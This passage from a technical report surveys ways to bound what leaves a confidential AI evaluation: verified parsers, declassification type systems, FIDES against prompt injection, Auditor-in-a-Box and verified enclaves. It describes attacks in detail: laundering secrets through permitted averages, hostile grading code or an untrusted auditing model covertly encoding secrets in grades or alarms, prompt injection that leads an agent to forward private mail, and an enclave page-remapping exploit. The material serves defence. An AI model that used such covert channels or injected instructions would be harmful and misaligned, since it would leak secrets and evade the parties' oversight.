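Zhou and colleagues used their parser to test eleven others, four of them commercial, and found 20 types of inconsistency. Their parser ran about four times slower than ordinary C libraries, and they intend it mainly as a reference for testing other software.

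#### Bytes after the end

A proof of non-malleability may cover only part of a message. In the EverParse family, a parser returns the value and the number of bytes it used, and the theorem applies only to those bytes. Zhou and colleagues likewise leave trailing bits out of their guarantee. A program could call a verified parser, get six valid grades and then forward the whole message, including a stolen key after the sixth letter. The filter can prevent this by checking that the parser used every byte or by releasing only the newly written record, and it should do both.

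Sharing memory with hostile code creates a similar gap. Ni and colleagues mention a later version of EverParse that also proves the absence of "double fetches", in which a program reads the same byte twice and may get different values. Many verified parsers avoid copying data in order to run faster, but a release filter handles only six bytes, so it can copy them with little delay.

#### Rules inside the grammar

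A format can contain the release rule as well as the layout. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) applies this approach to requests arriving at a server. It includes the access rules in the format, so any request that parses is authorised. Earlier uses of EverParse checked the structure of a message and left authorisation to other code.

The six-grade record already works like this, because the parties have agreed to release any valid record. They could also add conditions to the grammar, such as rejecting any record with more than three inconclusive grades, and both sides could see the rule in the same short file.

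### Fixed outputs in military networks and at Apple

Military organisations have long needed to release some data from secret systems. A cross-domain guard is a device that controls what passes between two networks with different security classifications. Guards work best with structured messages, such as reports of a ship's position. They can check each field against a rule, remove or blur details that the recipient is not allowed to see, and write a new message. Free text and images are harder to release automatically, so a person may have to review them.

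A guard that runs continuously lets out more information in total than a one-off evaluation. A position given to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude has about 233 million possible values, or nearly 28 bits. A thousand correctly formatted reports a day, each giving one position, could therefore carry 28,000 bits.

Apple applies fixed formats to logs in Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Engineers usually rely on detailed logs to fix problems, but a log can easily include part of a user's request. Apple says the service has no general-purpose logging, and that only logs and metrics it has specified in advance, given a fixed structure and audited can leave a machine. Several layers of review are meant to catch mistakes.

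This is a sensible defence against accidental leaks, and a confidential evaluation could use it for any diagnostic data the parties allow. It gives less protection against hostile code, which could still encode a lot of data in a specified metric. A single 64-bit counter reported every minute could carry up to 92,160 bits a day.

### Auditor-in-a-Box

Auditor-in-a-Box, an open-source prototype from 2026, is closer to the six-grade evaluation. It runs an open language model inside an enclave as an auditor between two parties. Before uploading any data, both parties sign a plan that lists the inputs, every prompt and piece of Python code that will run, and the outputs.

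In the developers' example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The enclave checks the question against the agreed scope, the model classifies the messages, and the company receives only totals.

The language model's behaviour is hard to predict, but the code that releases its answer can be simple and deterministic. The developers point out that such code can reduce the output to a single bit, for example yes or no. Each run then releases at most one bit, even if the model malfunctions or somebody manipulates it.

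The example plan doesn't go that far. Its output stage searches for patterns that look like personal information, requires a minimum group size of three and then checks the result against a policy. Like any search for forbidden content, the pattern search can miss information in an unexpected form.

The appeals process is another way for information to leave the enclave. A party that thinks the model has wrongly flagged it can correct its data or propose a further question, and the enclave records the outcome in a public log. If the appeal succeeds, a language model inside the enclave writes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." The one-bit limit on the answer doesn't apply to the log, where four words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry about 40 bits. A fixed list of reasons would be safer. Appeals can also lead to further runs, each of which may release another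 bit.

The developers acknowledge that the prototype is far from secure. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data. Plans and data may disappear if the enclave restarts. Nobody with a real interest in breaking the guarantees has tried. The prototype therefore demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show that the procedure would withstand an attack.

### What a parser proof leaves open

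A verified parser only establishes that the record contains six grades. The grades can still be false, since the grading code could report six passes without asking the model any questions.

Auditor-in-a-Box has the same problem with its one-bit answers. Because the model is open, a party can run its own copy and practise until it finds hidden text that reliably produces the answer it wants. Auditor-in-a-Box suggests having the enclave pick one of several models at random, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them. That makes a false answer less likely by improving the grading, and it leaves the output format unchanged.

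Hostile code can also leak information through its choice of valid answer. An untrusted auditing model might raise a false alarm whenever it found that a company was using a particular training technique. The company could later prove the accusation wrong, but anyone who knew what the alarm meant would already have learned that the company used the technique.

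## Declassification rules in programming languages

A parser can limit the record to 729 values, but it doesn't check where the grades came from. Since the 1970s, programming language researchers have developed a way to check this by following each secret through a program's source code and letting it influence the output only where the programmer has declared a release.

### Comparing two runs

The strictest rule is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It compares two runs of the same program that start with the same public inputs but different secrets. If the public outputs match for every such pair of runs, an observer can learn nothing about the secrets from them. In simplified notation, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, define the rule for a program c as:

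for all M₁ and M₂: M₁ =ₗ M₂ ⟹ c(M₁) =ₗ c(M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are starting memories, which each give a value to every variable. The symbol =ₗ means that two memories agree on every variable the observer can see, and c(M) is the memory when the program finishes. The definition covers only runs that finish.

No useful evaluation satisfies noninterference. If a developer replaced a safe model with a dangerous one, noninterference would require the six grades to stay the same. Password checkers break the rule too, because even a failed login shows that one guess was wrong.

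An evaluation therefore needs declassification, a deliberate exception that releases some function of a secret. The hard part is writing the exception so that hostile code can't use it to release anything else.

### Labels and two kinds of flow

In a security-typed language, each variable's type includes a label such as "public" or "secret". A label can also list the people who may read a value. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels. When a program combines two values, only people on both lists may read the result.

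In a confidential evaluation, only the developer may read the weights, and only the evaluator may read the tests. A grade depends on both, so nobody may read it until the program declassifies it.

A type checker examines the source code before the program runs and looks for two kinds of flow. An explicit flow copies a secret into a public variable:

```
result := weight
```

The checker rejects this line because `weight` is secret and `result` is public. An implicit flow reveals a secret through a decision:

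```
result := 0
if weight > 0 then result := 1
```

Neither line copies the weight, but `result` shows whether it is positive. To catch this, the checker also keeps a program-counter label, which records how secret the decisions leading to each line are. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, this label is secret too, so the checker rejects any assignment to a public variable.

Implicit flows are harder to catch while a program is running. If the weight is negative, the program skips the second assignment, so a monitor that checks only executed assignments detects no violation, even though the zero in `result` reveals something about the weight. Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, distinguishes static mechanisms, which enforce security before execution, from dynamic ones, which enforce it during execution. Static checking suits a release filter because both parties have the source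 code and can run the checker themselves before uploading any secrets.

### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) sort the many proposed declassification rules by whether they govern what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the program it happens, or when it happens.

A rule that answers only one of these questions can leave a serious gap. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a system may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The rule limits what the system releases but not who chooses the digits. An attacker who asks for different digits each time can collect all sixteen in four purchases.

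For the six-grade record, the parties need an answer to each question.

| Question | Possible rule | Attack if there is no rule |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Six grades and nothing else | A key follows the sixth grade |
| Who? | Only code that both sides trust determines the grades | The evaluator's code uses the grades to spell out weights |
| Where? | Only the filter's final step releases anything | An error message quotes a test question |
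| When? | Once, after both sides approve the run | The host repeats the run to collect more records |

Sabelfeld and Sands also suggest principles for judging such rules. One is that a permitted release must not mask another leak. Another is that permitting more releases must never make a secure program count as insecure. This second principle is sensible, but it means a program can pass simply because its list of permitted releases is long, so the parties should read the list before they rely on the checker's verdict.

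### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers' own rule, delimited release, answers the question of what a program may reveal. The programmer marks each permitted release with a `declassify` command around an expression, known as an escape hatch. Suppose a program c has escape hatches e₁ to eₙ, all of which release data to the observer. It satisfies delimited release if:

for all M₁ and M₂: (M₁ =ₗ M₂ and eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every i) ⟹ c(M₁) =ₗ c(M₂)

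Delimited release requires that if two sets of secrets give the same value for every agreed expression, or "escape hatch", they also give the same public output. The definition evaluates each expression in the starting memory, before the program changes anything. If the program has no escape hatches, delimited release is the same as noninterference.

If the agreed expression is the six-grade record, it sorts all possible secrets into at most 729 groups, one for each possible record. An observer can learn which group the secrets belong to, but cannot distinguish between secrets in the same group.

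An escape hatch can also include a condition. Suppose the program codes the three grades as 1, 2 and 3, and a public variable `approved` is 1 if both parties have approved the run and 0 otherwise. If the agreed expression is `grade * approved`, then without approval its value is always 0, so it reveals nothing about the grade.

### Laundering a secret through an average

Sabelfeld and Myers designed delimited release to stop laundering, in which a program uses a permitted release to reveal a different secret. In their main example, a program is allowed to release a company's average salary. An attacker overwrites every salary with one employee's salary before the program computes the average, so the average reveals exactly what that person earns.

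The same attack works on test scores. Suppose a program may release the average of 500 scores, and `w` is a secret number from the model's weights:

```
s1 := w;  s2 := w;  ...  s500 := w
average := declassify((s1 + s2 + ... + s500) / 500, public)
```

The second line is exactly what the parties agreed to, but its result is `w`. Two runs with the same original scores, one with `w` equal to 2 and the other with `w` equal to 3, show that the program violates delimited release. The agreed average of the original scores is the same in both runs, so the outputs should match, but the program releases 2 in the first run and 3 in the second.

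The type system detects this without running the program. For each part of the program, it lists the variables that the part changes, U, and the variables that appear inside a `declassify` command, D. When one part follows another, the rule is:

U₁ ∩ D₂ = ∅

If a program changes a variable, it may not later declassify an expression that contains that variable. Here, the first line changes all 500 scores and the second declassifies an expression that contains them, so the checker rejects the program. Sabelfeld and Myers prove that every program their type system accepts satisfies delimited release.

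Loops need a stricter rule because repeating a permitted one-bit release can reveal much more than one bit. In another of their examples, a shopping program is allowed to reveal whether an electronic wallet holds enough money for a purchase. An attacker can ask about amounts of 8, 4, 2 and 1, subtracting the amount from the wallet after each yes. If the wallet holds 11, the answers are yes, no, yes and yes, and adding the amounts that got a yes (8 + 2 + 1) gives the full balance. The type system rejects this loop because the loop changes variables that it also declassifies.

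The type system cannot track what is released across separate runs, however. An evaluator allowed to ask whether a score exceeds a threshold could ask again with a different threshold in the next run, so the parties still have to limit the number of runs.

#### Where the rule is too strict or too lenient

The type system also rejects some harmless programs. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then declassifies the result. The parity reveals less than the original number, but the checker rejects the program because the variable has changed. It would reject most legitimate grading code for the same reason, since that code calculates and stores the scores before averaging them.

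The definition of delimited release accepts some harmful programs. Suppose the parties agree to release the hash of a short secret, such as a password. If no other password has the same hash, any two runs with the same hash also have the same password. As Sabelfeld and Sands point out, a program that released the password itself would therefore satisfy delimited release. The definition does not account for how hard it is to recover a password from its hash.

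This matters for a confidential evaluation because the attestation includes hashes of the model and the tests. The type system would still reject a line that copied a secret directly to the output, so the parties should require the program to pass the type check as well as satisfy the definition. It would be simpler to calculate the hashes in separate code and leave them off the filter's list of permitted releases.

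Delimited release also cannot express a choice such as "either this score or that one, but not both". If both scores appear in escape hatches, the definition allows the program to release both.

### When the evaluator supplies part of the code

Delimited release doesn't restrict who influences a release, which matters a great deal when an evaluator's secret code runs next to a developer's weights. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers addressed this problem with robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can influence the program learn no more than one who can only watch it.

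A type system can enforce robust declassification by adding integrity labels, which show whether an attacker may have influenced a value. A program may declassify a value only if both the value and the decision to release it are trusted. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic added a weaker property, qualified robustness, which gives untrusted code a limited ability to affect what a program releases.

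The developer does not trust the evaluator's grading code or the grades it produces. Robust declassification would therefore stop the filter from releasing any grades, even legitimate ones. The danger is that the grading code could encode the developer's secrets in the grades.

The filter could get around the rule through endorsement, which deliberately marks untrusted data as trusted. If it endorsed any six valid grades, the program would pass the check for robust declassification, but hostile code could still use the grades to leak about nine bits of the weights.

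*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse data only if the person who supplied them could also read them. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a bidder who cannot read a rival's bid might still submit "the rival's bid plus one". Transparent endorsement prevents the auctioneer from accepting this bid, because the bidder doesn't know the value of what they submitted.

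The two restrictions are difficult to combine because each exception affects the other. Once a program has endorsed an attacker's input, that input may legitimately influence later releases. Nonmalleable information flow therefore compares two runs after a release or endorsement only if the released or endorsed values match.

Under the combined rule, the filter cannot declassify grades that the evaluator's secret code has calculated from the weights, because the evaluator influenced those grades. It also cannot endorse them, because the evaluator cannot read them. The program would have to endorse the evaluator's material when that material enters the enclave, before it has any contact with the weights.

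The evaluator can read both its tests and its grading code, so the rule allows the program to endorse either at that stage. If the developer accepts a list of questions, the evaluator controls only what the model is asked, and a public program can do the grading, whereas accepting secret code lets the evaluator control what the enclave calculates from the weights. The type system cannot determine whether accepting that code is wise. The safest arrangement is probably for the evaluator to supply only the questions and a marking key, although it then has to reveal its grading method.

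### Languages for enclaves

Type systems normally assume that the computer runs the program as written, but in a confidential evaluation the host may try to change the program or read its memory. *Automatic Enforcement of Expressive Security Policies Using Enclaves* (Gollamudi and Chong, 2016) presents a small language that accounts for such attackers. The programmer states which data need protection, and the method automatically determines which code and data to put in enclaves.

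Gollamudi and Chong's language supports delimited release. It also supports erasure policies, which require a program to delete data at a certain point. An evaluator could use an erasure policy to require the enclave to delete the tests after the run. Gollamudi and Chong consider attackers who can corrupt code outside the enclave and, in some cases, inside it.

DFLATE, a later language, covers programs that run on several machines. Gollamudi, Chong and Arden (2019), in *Information Flow Control for Distributed Trusted Execution Environments*, point out that encrypting a message does not hide the fact that an enclave sent it:

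```
if failed then send encrypted_message
```

When a program checks `failed` to decide whether to send a message, the host cannot read the message but can see whether it was sent, and so learns whether the model failed. DFLATE gives each channel one policy for the contents of messages and another for the conditions under which a program may send them. The checker rejects the line that sends the message if the host is not allowed to know the value of `failed`.

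DFLATE also treats each enclave program as a separate party that can be identified by its hash. A developer can therefore trust a program with a specific hash to read the weights without trusting the machine's owner. Similarly, a key service releases a decryption key only to an enclave with the right measurement.

Gollamudi and colleagues prove two noninterference theorems. The first guarantees confidentiality and integrity for the final result of a computation. The second guarantees only confidentiality, but does so against an attacker who watches a compromised machine throughout the run. A host can always block or delay messages, so it could withhold a record that showed a failure. If the record arrives, its contents are what the enclave produced.

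Neither theorem covers the release of the six grades, because both apply only to secrets that the program never declassifies to the observer. Gollamudi and colleagues expect DFLATE to also satisfy guarantees that allow controlled release, but do not prove it. They assume that the enclave hardware, cryptography, compiler and supporting software all work correctly. Their model includes only passive attackers and leaves out timing, memory access patterns and whether a program finishes.

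### FIDES and outputs of limited capacity

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft apply similar ideas to AI agents, which use a language model to decide what to do and software tools to do it. Their system, FIDES, protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. An agent that follows them might forward private messages to the attacker.

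FIDES keeps untrusted data in variables that the main language model cannot see. To get information about the data, the main model queries a second, isolated model that has no access to tools. The second model's answer must fit a type that the main model specifies in advance. The software can enforce this by preventing the second model from generating anything else.

The types form an order according to how much information they can carry:

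true or false ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

Each value's label includes its type as well as its confidentiality and integrity. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source while refusing free text from that source. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any contains a meeting request. The isolated model first returns only a yes or no to the main model. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another hidden variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading it.

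The six-grade record uses the same principle, since each grade is a choice from a list of three. But FIDES' labels do not track the total information a program has released. Under the paper's rule for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers together still have the type "true or false", although they carry two bits. Hostile code could therefore send a 128-bit key as 128 separate yes-or-no answers, unless the policy also limited the number of answers.

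Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers direct copying but not implicit flows, so an observer could learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect prevent an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With both agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and no security policies enforced, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. When the researchers enforced their policies, they found no genuine successful attack on either agent.

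| Ordinary tasks completed, average of four settings | No policies | Policies enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% |

The policies halved the basic agent's success rate but lowered FIDES' rate much less. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES' advantage over the basic agent under these policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

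These results support using labels against prompt injection, but they provide little evidence about limited output types. Costa and colleagues tested a version without the mechanism that enforces those types because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it.

### The cost of labels

A type checker cannot verify the labels it is given. If a programmer marks a file of test questions as public, the checker will let the program print them. Correct labels can also be hard to choose. AgentDojo, the benchmark used in the FIDES experiment, did not include labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Developers can't rely on this method outside a benchmark, because they don't have a complete list of future attacks.

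Labelling a whole AI system would also take a lot of work. Security-typed languages are mostly small research languages or extensions of ordinary ones, such as Jif, which extends Java. Large models run on a mixture of Python, specialised GPU code and outside libraries. In the 2026 pilot, Google could not justify the engineering work of running its model with functions from public libraries alone, and rewriting everything in a security-typed language would take far more.

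Another difficulty is that the other party cannot run the type checker on secret code. A public checker inside the enclave could check the code instead, as in CAT-SGX, but the owner would still have to write it in a form the checker could analyse.

Using fewer labels can reduce the work. *Types for Information Flow Control* (2018) contrasts fine-grained systems, which label every value, with coarse-grained ones, which give one label to a whole computation. The parties could label all output from the model and the grading code as secret, without analysing either program. They would then need detailed type checking only for the code that turns this secret data into a public record.

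### Checking only the filter

Sabelfeld and Myers suggest a similar division for ordinary software, with the security-critical part written in Jif and the rest in Java. The Jif part would reveal no more inside the larger program than it would alone. For an evaluation, this works only if the sandbox and the virtual machine's settings prevent anything from bypassing the filter.

A simple filter might receive a message `m` and release its grades if they are valid:

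```
if valid(m) then out := grades(m)
```

The type checker would reject this line for two reasons. It copies secret grades to a public output, and it uses a secret message to decide whether to release anything. The programmer has to declare both releases:

```
if declassify(valid(m), public)
then out := declassify(grades(m), public)
else skip
```

The corrected version shows that the filter also conveys information when it releases nothing. Adding this outcome to the 729 possible records increases the record's capacity by only about 0.002 bits, but the parties should count it, particularly if they allow many runs.

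Delimited release would not detect grading code that sent a signal by running forever, because the definition compares only runs that finish. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) addresses such leaks with a type system that permits some of them but stops attackers from controlling them. Cecchetti verified all the theorems in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The filter also must not change `m` before it releases the grades, or the checker will reject it. Copying the message into the filter's own memory counts as a change, so it has to happen before the part of the program that the parties check.

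With these precautions, the type check shows that if the filter receives the same message in two runs, it releases the same record, whatever the weights and tests are. The code is only a few lines long, so labelling it takes little work and a mistaken label is easy to spot.

But the check begins when the message arrives, so it cannot detect laundering inside the grading code. To rule that out, the parties would have to check the grading code too.

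This is realistic for a multiple-choice test, where the grading code only has to count the model's answers that match a key. The evaluator could keep the questions and the key secret while both sides check the code. Free-text answers are harder because the grader may be a language model. The parties could agree on an open model and a public prompt, much as Auditor-in-a-Box does, but a type checker could establish only that the grade depends on the grading model's input, not that the grade is fair.

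## Machine-checked proofs of the filter and the software beneath it

Anyone relying on a type check of the filter's source code must still assume that the compiled program does what the source describes, that it finishes, and that no other code overwrites it while it runs. A machine-checked proof can remove some of these assumptions. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules.

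Ordinary testing can cover every possible message for a filter this small. A six-byte message has 256⁶ possible values, about 281 trillion, and a computer that tried a billion a second would finish in a little over three days. But the tests would show only how the filter behaved under the test conditions. A filter that behaved differently after a certain date, or when a certain number in the model's weights was even, could pass every time. A proof can cover every message in combination with every possible state of the enclave's memory.

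### The theorem for the six-grade record

Let m be the message that the filter receives and σ everything else in the enclave's memory, including the weights, the tests and any leftover data. As before, p is the parser and s the serialiser. E is a fixed failure record, for example six letter Es. The simple filter emitted nothing when a message was invalid, but a failure record is better here, because silence could also mean that the filter had crashed. The parties want a proof that, for every m and every σ, the compiled filter finishes and:

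out(m, σ) = s(p(m)) if p(m) ≠ ⊥

out(m, σ) = E if p(m) = ⊥

They also need the theorem to state that the filter writes nothing else to any place that the host or either party can read.

If both sides can read the grading code, they could ask for a stronger theorem. Let a be the model's answers to a multiple-choice test, k the marking key and f the agreed function that turns them into six grades. The theorem would require the output to equal s(f(a, k)), which would also rule out grading code that chose grades to encode a secret.

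Five separate properties make up the theorem, and a project can prove some of them without the others.

Functional correctness means the filter's output matches the formula. Memory safety means the filter never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. A proof of correctness usually depends on memory safety, because a stray write could change the filter's instructions or variables.

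The two-run secrecy property requires the output to stay the same when σ changes and m does not. Here it follows from functional correctness because, for any states σ₁ and σ₂, out(m, σ₁) and out(m, σ₂) both equal the value the formula gives for m. The argument works only because the formula allows exactly one output for each message and covers everything an observer can see.

Experience with larger systems fits this pattern. Reid reports in *End-to-end verification of information flow security for C and assembly programs* that it took over 200,000 lines of proof to show that the code of mCertiKOS, a small operating system kernel, matches an abstract description, and just over 6,000 more to prove secrecy.

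Termination means that the filter always finishes, so it cannot signal by running forever, which delimited release would not detect.

The last property is preservation by compilation. A compiler can keep a program's results correct and still expose its secrets. For example, programmers often overwrite a key with zeros after using it, but a compiler may delete that step because nothing reads the memory afterwards. To deal with this, the parties can prove the properties about the machine code itself, use a compiler that comes with its own proof, or trust an ordinary compiler. *End-to-end Verification of Information-flow Security for C and Assembly Programs*, the paper that Reid discusses, takes the second approach. It links proofs about C code to proofs about assembly code so that two states an observer cannot tell apart at one level remain indistinguishable at the next.

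### Ironclad Apps

The closest precedent for the whole theorem is *Ironclad Apps* (2014). Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues wanted to let a user send secret data to a remote machine with a guarantee that every instruction executed there follows an abstract specification of the application. They therefore had to verify everything that ran on the machine: a kernel, drivers, system libraries, cryptographic routines and four applications.

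One of the applications is a notary, which assigns an order to documents. Its specification is an abstract machine that holds a secret signing key and a counter. When somebody submits a document's hash, the machine adds one to the counter and returns a signature on the hash and the new count. The specification leaves out memory, network packets and processor instructions. The proof has to show that the real program, which must handle all of these, never does anything the abstract machine would not do.

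The programmers wrote the code and its proof together in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A compiler then translated both into assembly code with the proof hints attached, and a second tool verified the assembly code against a formal description of the processor. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the second verification would fail if the compiler introduced a mistake. Programmers could build an ordinary release filter the same way, and a corrupted compiler like Thompson's then couldn't plant a back door in the verified code unnoticed.

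The notary cannot satisfy strict noninterference because its signatures depend on its secret key. Ironclad therefore uses the abstract specification as the declassification rule. The program may release the values that the abstract machine would release, and a proof comparing two runs shows that its output depends on secrets in no other way. For an evaluation, the abstract machine would take a message and return either six grades or the failure record.

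A proof about a program helps a remote user only if the user can tell that the program is running. Ironclad therefore uses a security chip to tie the application's public key to a hash of the loaded software. A confidential evaluation needs the same binding of F and K, but in Ironclad the hash identifies software that has been proved correct from the kernel up.

The fourth application is the most relevant to evaluation results. It is a database that answers statistical questions about people's records with differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the answers. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of the database that differ in one person's record, and A is the program that answers a question. A satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible answers:

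Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so an answer reveals little about whether the person's record was there. The program achieves this by adding random noise. The amount of noise needed depends on the most that one record can change the exact answer, and proving that bound again means comparing two runs. The program also keeps a budget that each answer reduces, and it stops answering questions once the budget is used up. A grading program could use the same method to limit what repeated scores reveal about any single test question, although noise would make each score less exact.

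Ironclad needed nearly five lines of proof for every line of executable code and took about three person-years. That was little effort by the standards of the time, and it produced the complete software for four small services. The software did not include anything like a GPU driver or a program for running a language model.

The proof assumes that the processor and security chip behave as formally described and that the verification tools and specifications are correct. It does not cover side channels such as timing, and the host can still cut the connection.

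### A proof that the grading code can only call the filter

Verifying every instruction is impractical for most of the code in an evaluation, because one party's code is secret and all of it is large. A more modest goal is to prove that this code, whatever it computes, can send data out only through a small approved library. The earlier paper *Moat* introduced a way to prove that an SGX enclave program keeps its secrets, combining a formal model of the hardware with automated theorem proving. In *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions*, Sinha, Costa and colleagues (2016) chose to prove this simpler property so that their method would scale to larger programs.

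They call it information release confinement. The application may compute anything it likes, but it can write outside the enclave only by calling the library's `send` function, which encrypts the data. Their verifier, called /Confidential, works as follows:

1. A compiler inserts checks into the application. For example, before an instruction writes through a pointer, a check confirms that the destination is inside the enclave and that the program is allowed to write there.
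2. The verifier translates the finished machine code into a logical language, one procedure at a time.
3. It attaches a condition to every write, call, jump and return. A return, for instance, must go back to the place that made the call.
4. An SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for proofs of logical formulas, tries to prove that each condition always holds.

The conditions on jumps and returns matter as much as those on writes. In the paper's example, a program adds up a list of values and writes the total into a buffer without checking that it fits. An attacker could supply data that overruns the buffer and overwrites the procedure's return address. The program would then jump to instructions the attacker chose and might skip the checks.

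Because the verifier examines machine code, the compiler does not have to be trustworthy, and suppliers can deliver libraries without their source, which would suit an evaluator with secret grading code. The method resembles CAT-SGX, which looks for a fixed pattern of inserted checks. /Confidential instead proves that the checks are sufficient, so it can accept code from which the compiler has removed unnecessary ones.

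Sinha and colleagues tested their verifier on six programs of between 14 and 155 kilobytes. The solver proved almost 24,000 conditions, most of them in under 20 seconds each. It hit the 30-minute limit on 45 others and wrongly reported four as violations. All four were in one procedure, where the compiler's analysis correctly showed that a check was unnecessary but the verifier's did not.

That is a success rate of 99.8 per cent, but only one of the six programs, a fluid simulation, passed completely, and its verification took about three hours. The remaining 0.2 per cent is serious when the parties are rivals, because every unproved condition concerns either a write that might go to the wrong place or a return that might leave protected memory open to later writes. An attacker who knows the verifier's weaknesses could write code to produce such gaps, whereas the six programs were ordinary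 ones that nobody had written to defeat the tool. The parties would have to reject any program with an unproved condition and ask its owner to rewrite the procedure.

The proof does not cover the library either. Sinha and colleagues leave verifying `send` to future work, arguing that it needs to be done only once. They exclude covert and side channels. Their property also assumes that an attacker sees only ciphertext, whereas in an evaluation the rival holds the decryption key. If the parties replaced `send` with the release filter, however, the verifier would show that the grading code can reach the outside only by calling the filter, and a proof of the filter would show what it lets out.

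The inserted checks slowed an earlier set of programs by 15 per cent on average. They apply only to code on the main processor, so the method would work for a grading program but not for a model on a GPU.

### Komodo and the cost of verifying an enclave

Both proofs assume that the hardware isolates the enclave. In SGX, this isolation depends on complicated instructions that probably run as microcode, a closed layer inside the processor. Intel has verified abstract models of SGX, but *Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) found no formal connection between those models and the implementation, in which Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability.

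Komodo implements most enclave functions in a small verified program, the monitor, instead of in the processor. The hardware only has to provide isolated memory, a privileged mode for the monitor, random numbers and a basis for attestation. The monitor records which enclave owns each page of memory, starts and stops enclaves, and produces their attestations.

Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved that the monitor's assembly code follows its specification, and that the specification satisfies a form of noninterference. Under this property, a malicious operating system colluding with a malicious enclave learns nothing about another enclave's secrets, apart from four declared kinds of release. The operating system can see what kind of exception or interrupt stopped the enclave, that the enclave chose to exit, the value it returned on exit, and which memory pages it took or gave back while running.

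The proof contains a separate axiom for each release of information, with conditions on when it applies. One axiom allows the operating system to learn the number of the system call an enclave has made, which is stored in a particular register. This axiom holds only just after a system call, because if a timer interrupt had stopped the enclave instead, the register might contain a secret. Ferraiuolo and colleagues compare this approach to delimited release.

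These exceptions would matter in an evaluation. Under Komodo, an enclave's return value holds 32 bits, more than three times the capacity of the six-grade record, and the monitor passes it to the host without interpreting it. The proof is still correct, because the designers declared this release. But the parties would have to show that the filter always returns the same value, and keep the grading code away from any memory the enclave shares with the host, because Komodo lets an enclave write anything there.

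The monitor has 2,710 lines of implementation and 18,655 lines of proof, or about seven lines of proof for each line of code. Checking the proofs takes four hours on a single core. The work took about two person-years, not counting a hash function from an earlier project. About six months of that went into adding a feature that lets enclaves claim memory while they run, and only three weeks of this were spent updating the secrecy proofs.

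Komodo was never ready for use. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap hobbyist computer that lacks isolated memory and hardware attestation, so it offered no practical security. The prototype also ran the monitor and all enclaves on a single processor core, because proofs about programs that run at the same time are much harder. According to Microsoft's *Project Komodo*, the company no longer maintains the code.

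### VeriSMo and other layers under a confidential virtual machine

A current evaluation would more likely run in a confidential virtual machine. On AMD's SEV-SNP, software inside the machine must handle some jobs itself because the host is untrusted, such as confirming which memory pages are private. A small security module can do these jobs at the most privileged of four levels, while the guest operating system runs at a lower one. The module can also keep a running record of software loaded after launch, which the SEV-SNP hardware does not do.

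*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) presents the first verified module of this kind, written in Rust and verified with Verus for functional correctness, memory safety and the flow of secrets. The host can interrupt the module at any moment and change the state of the hardware, so the proof has two parts. The first covers an abstract model of the machine in which a hostile host may act between any two steps. The second shows that each hardware operation in the module's code meets the conditions that the model requires.

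This work turned up a real flaw, which AMD's own module shared. Suppose one page of physical memory holds the module's secret key. The attack needs a dishonest guest system and a dishonest host:

1. The guest asks the module to mark one of the guest's own pages as shared with the host. The module agrees.
2. The host changes the memory map so that the guest's page number now leads to the physical page with the key.
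3. The guest asks the module to make its page private again. The module approves the page and gives the guest access, and the guest reads the key.

The module had used a lock to stop two processors from changing the page at once, and had checked that the page belonged to the guest. Neither protects against the host moving the page. The remedy is to erase a page after approving it and before handing it over. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in May 2023, and AMD fixed it. A reviewer could easily have missed the flaw, since every line of the code looks reasonable.

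The proofs were also shorter, relative to the code, than Komodo's. Adding up the paper's figures gives 8,821 lines of executable code and 13,345 of proof, or about one and a half lines of proof per line of code. Rust's compiler already enforces many rules about memory, so the programmer doesn't have to prove them. Checking the proofs takes about six minutes on a 32-core machine, or three minutes on 128 cores according to the conference slides for *VeriSMo* (2024). In benchmarks, Linux ran almost as fast with the module as without it.

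VeriSMo still depends on the correctness of Verus, the Rust compiler and an outside cryptographic library that has its own proofs. The operating system above it remains unverified. Moving the release filter into the module's privileged level could help an evaluation, because a flaw in the guest kernel could not alter the filter there. Data could still bypass the filter, however, because the guest kernel can share its own memory with the host.

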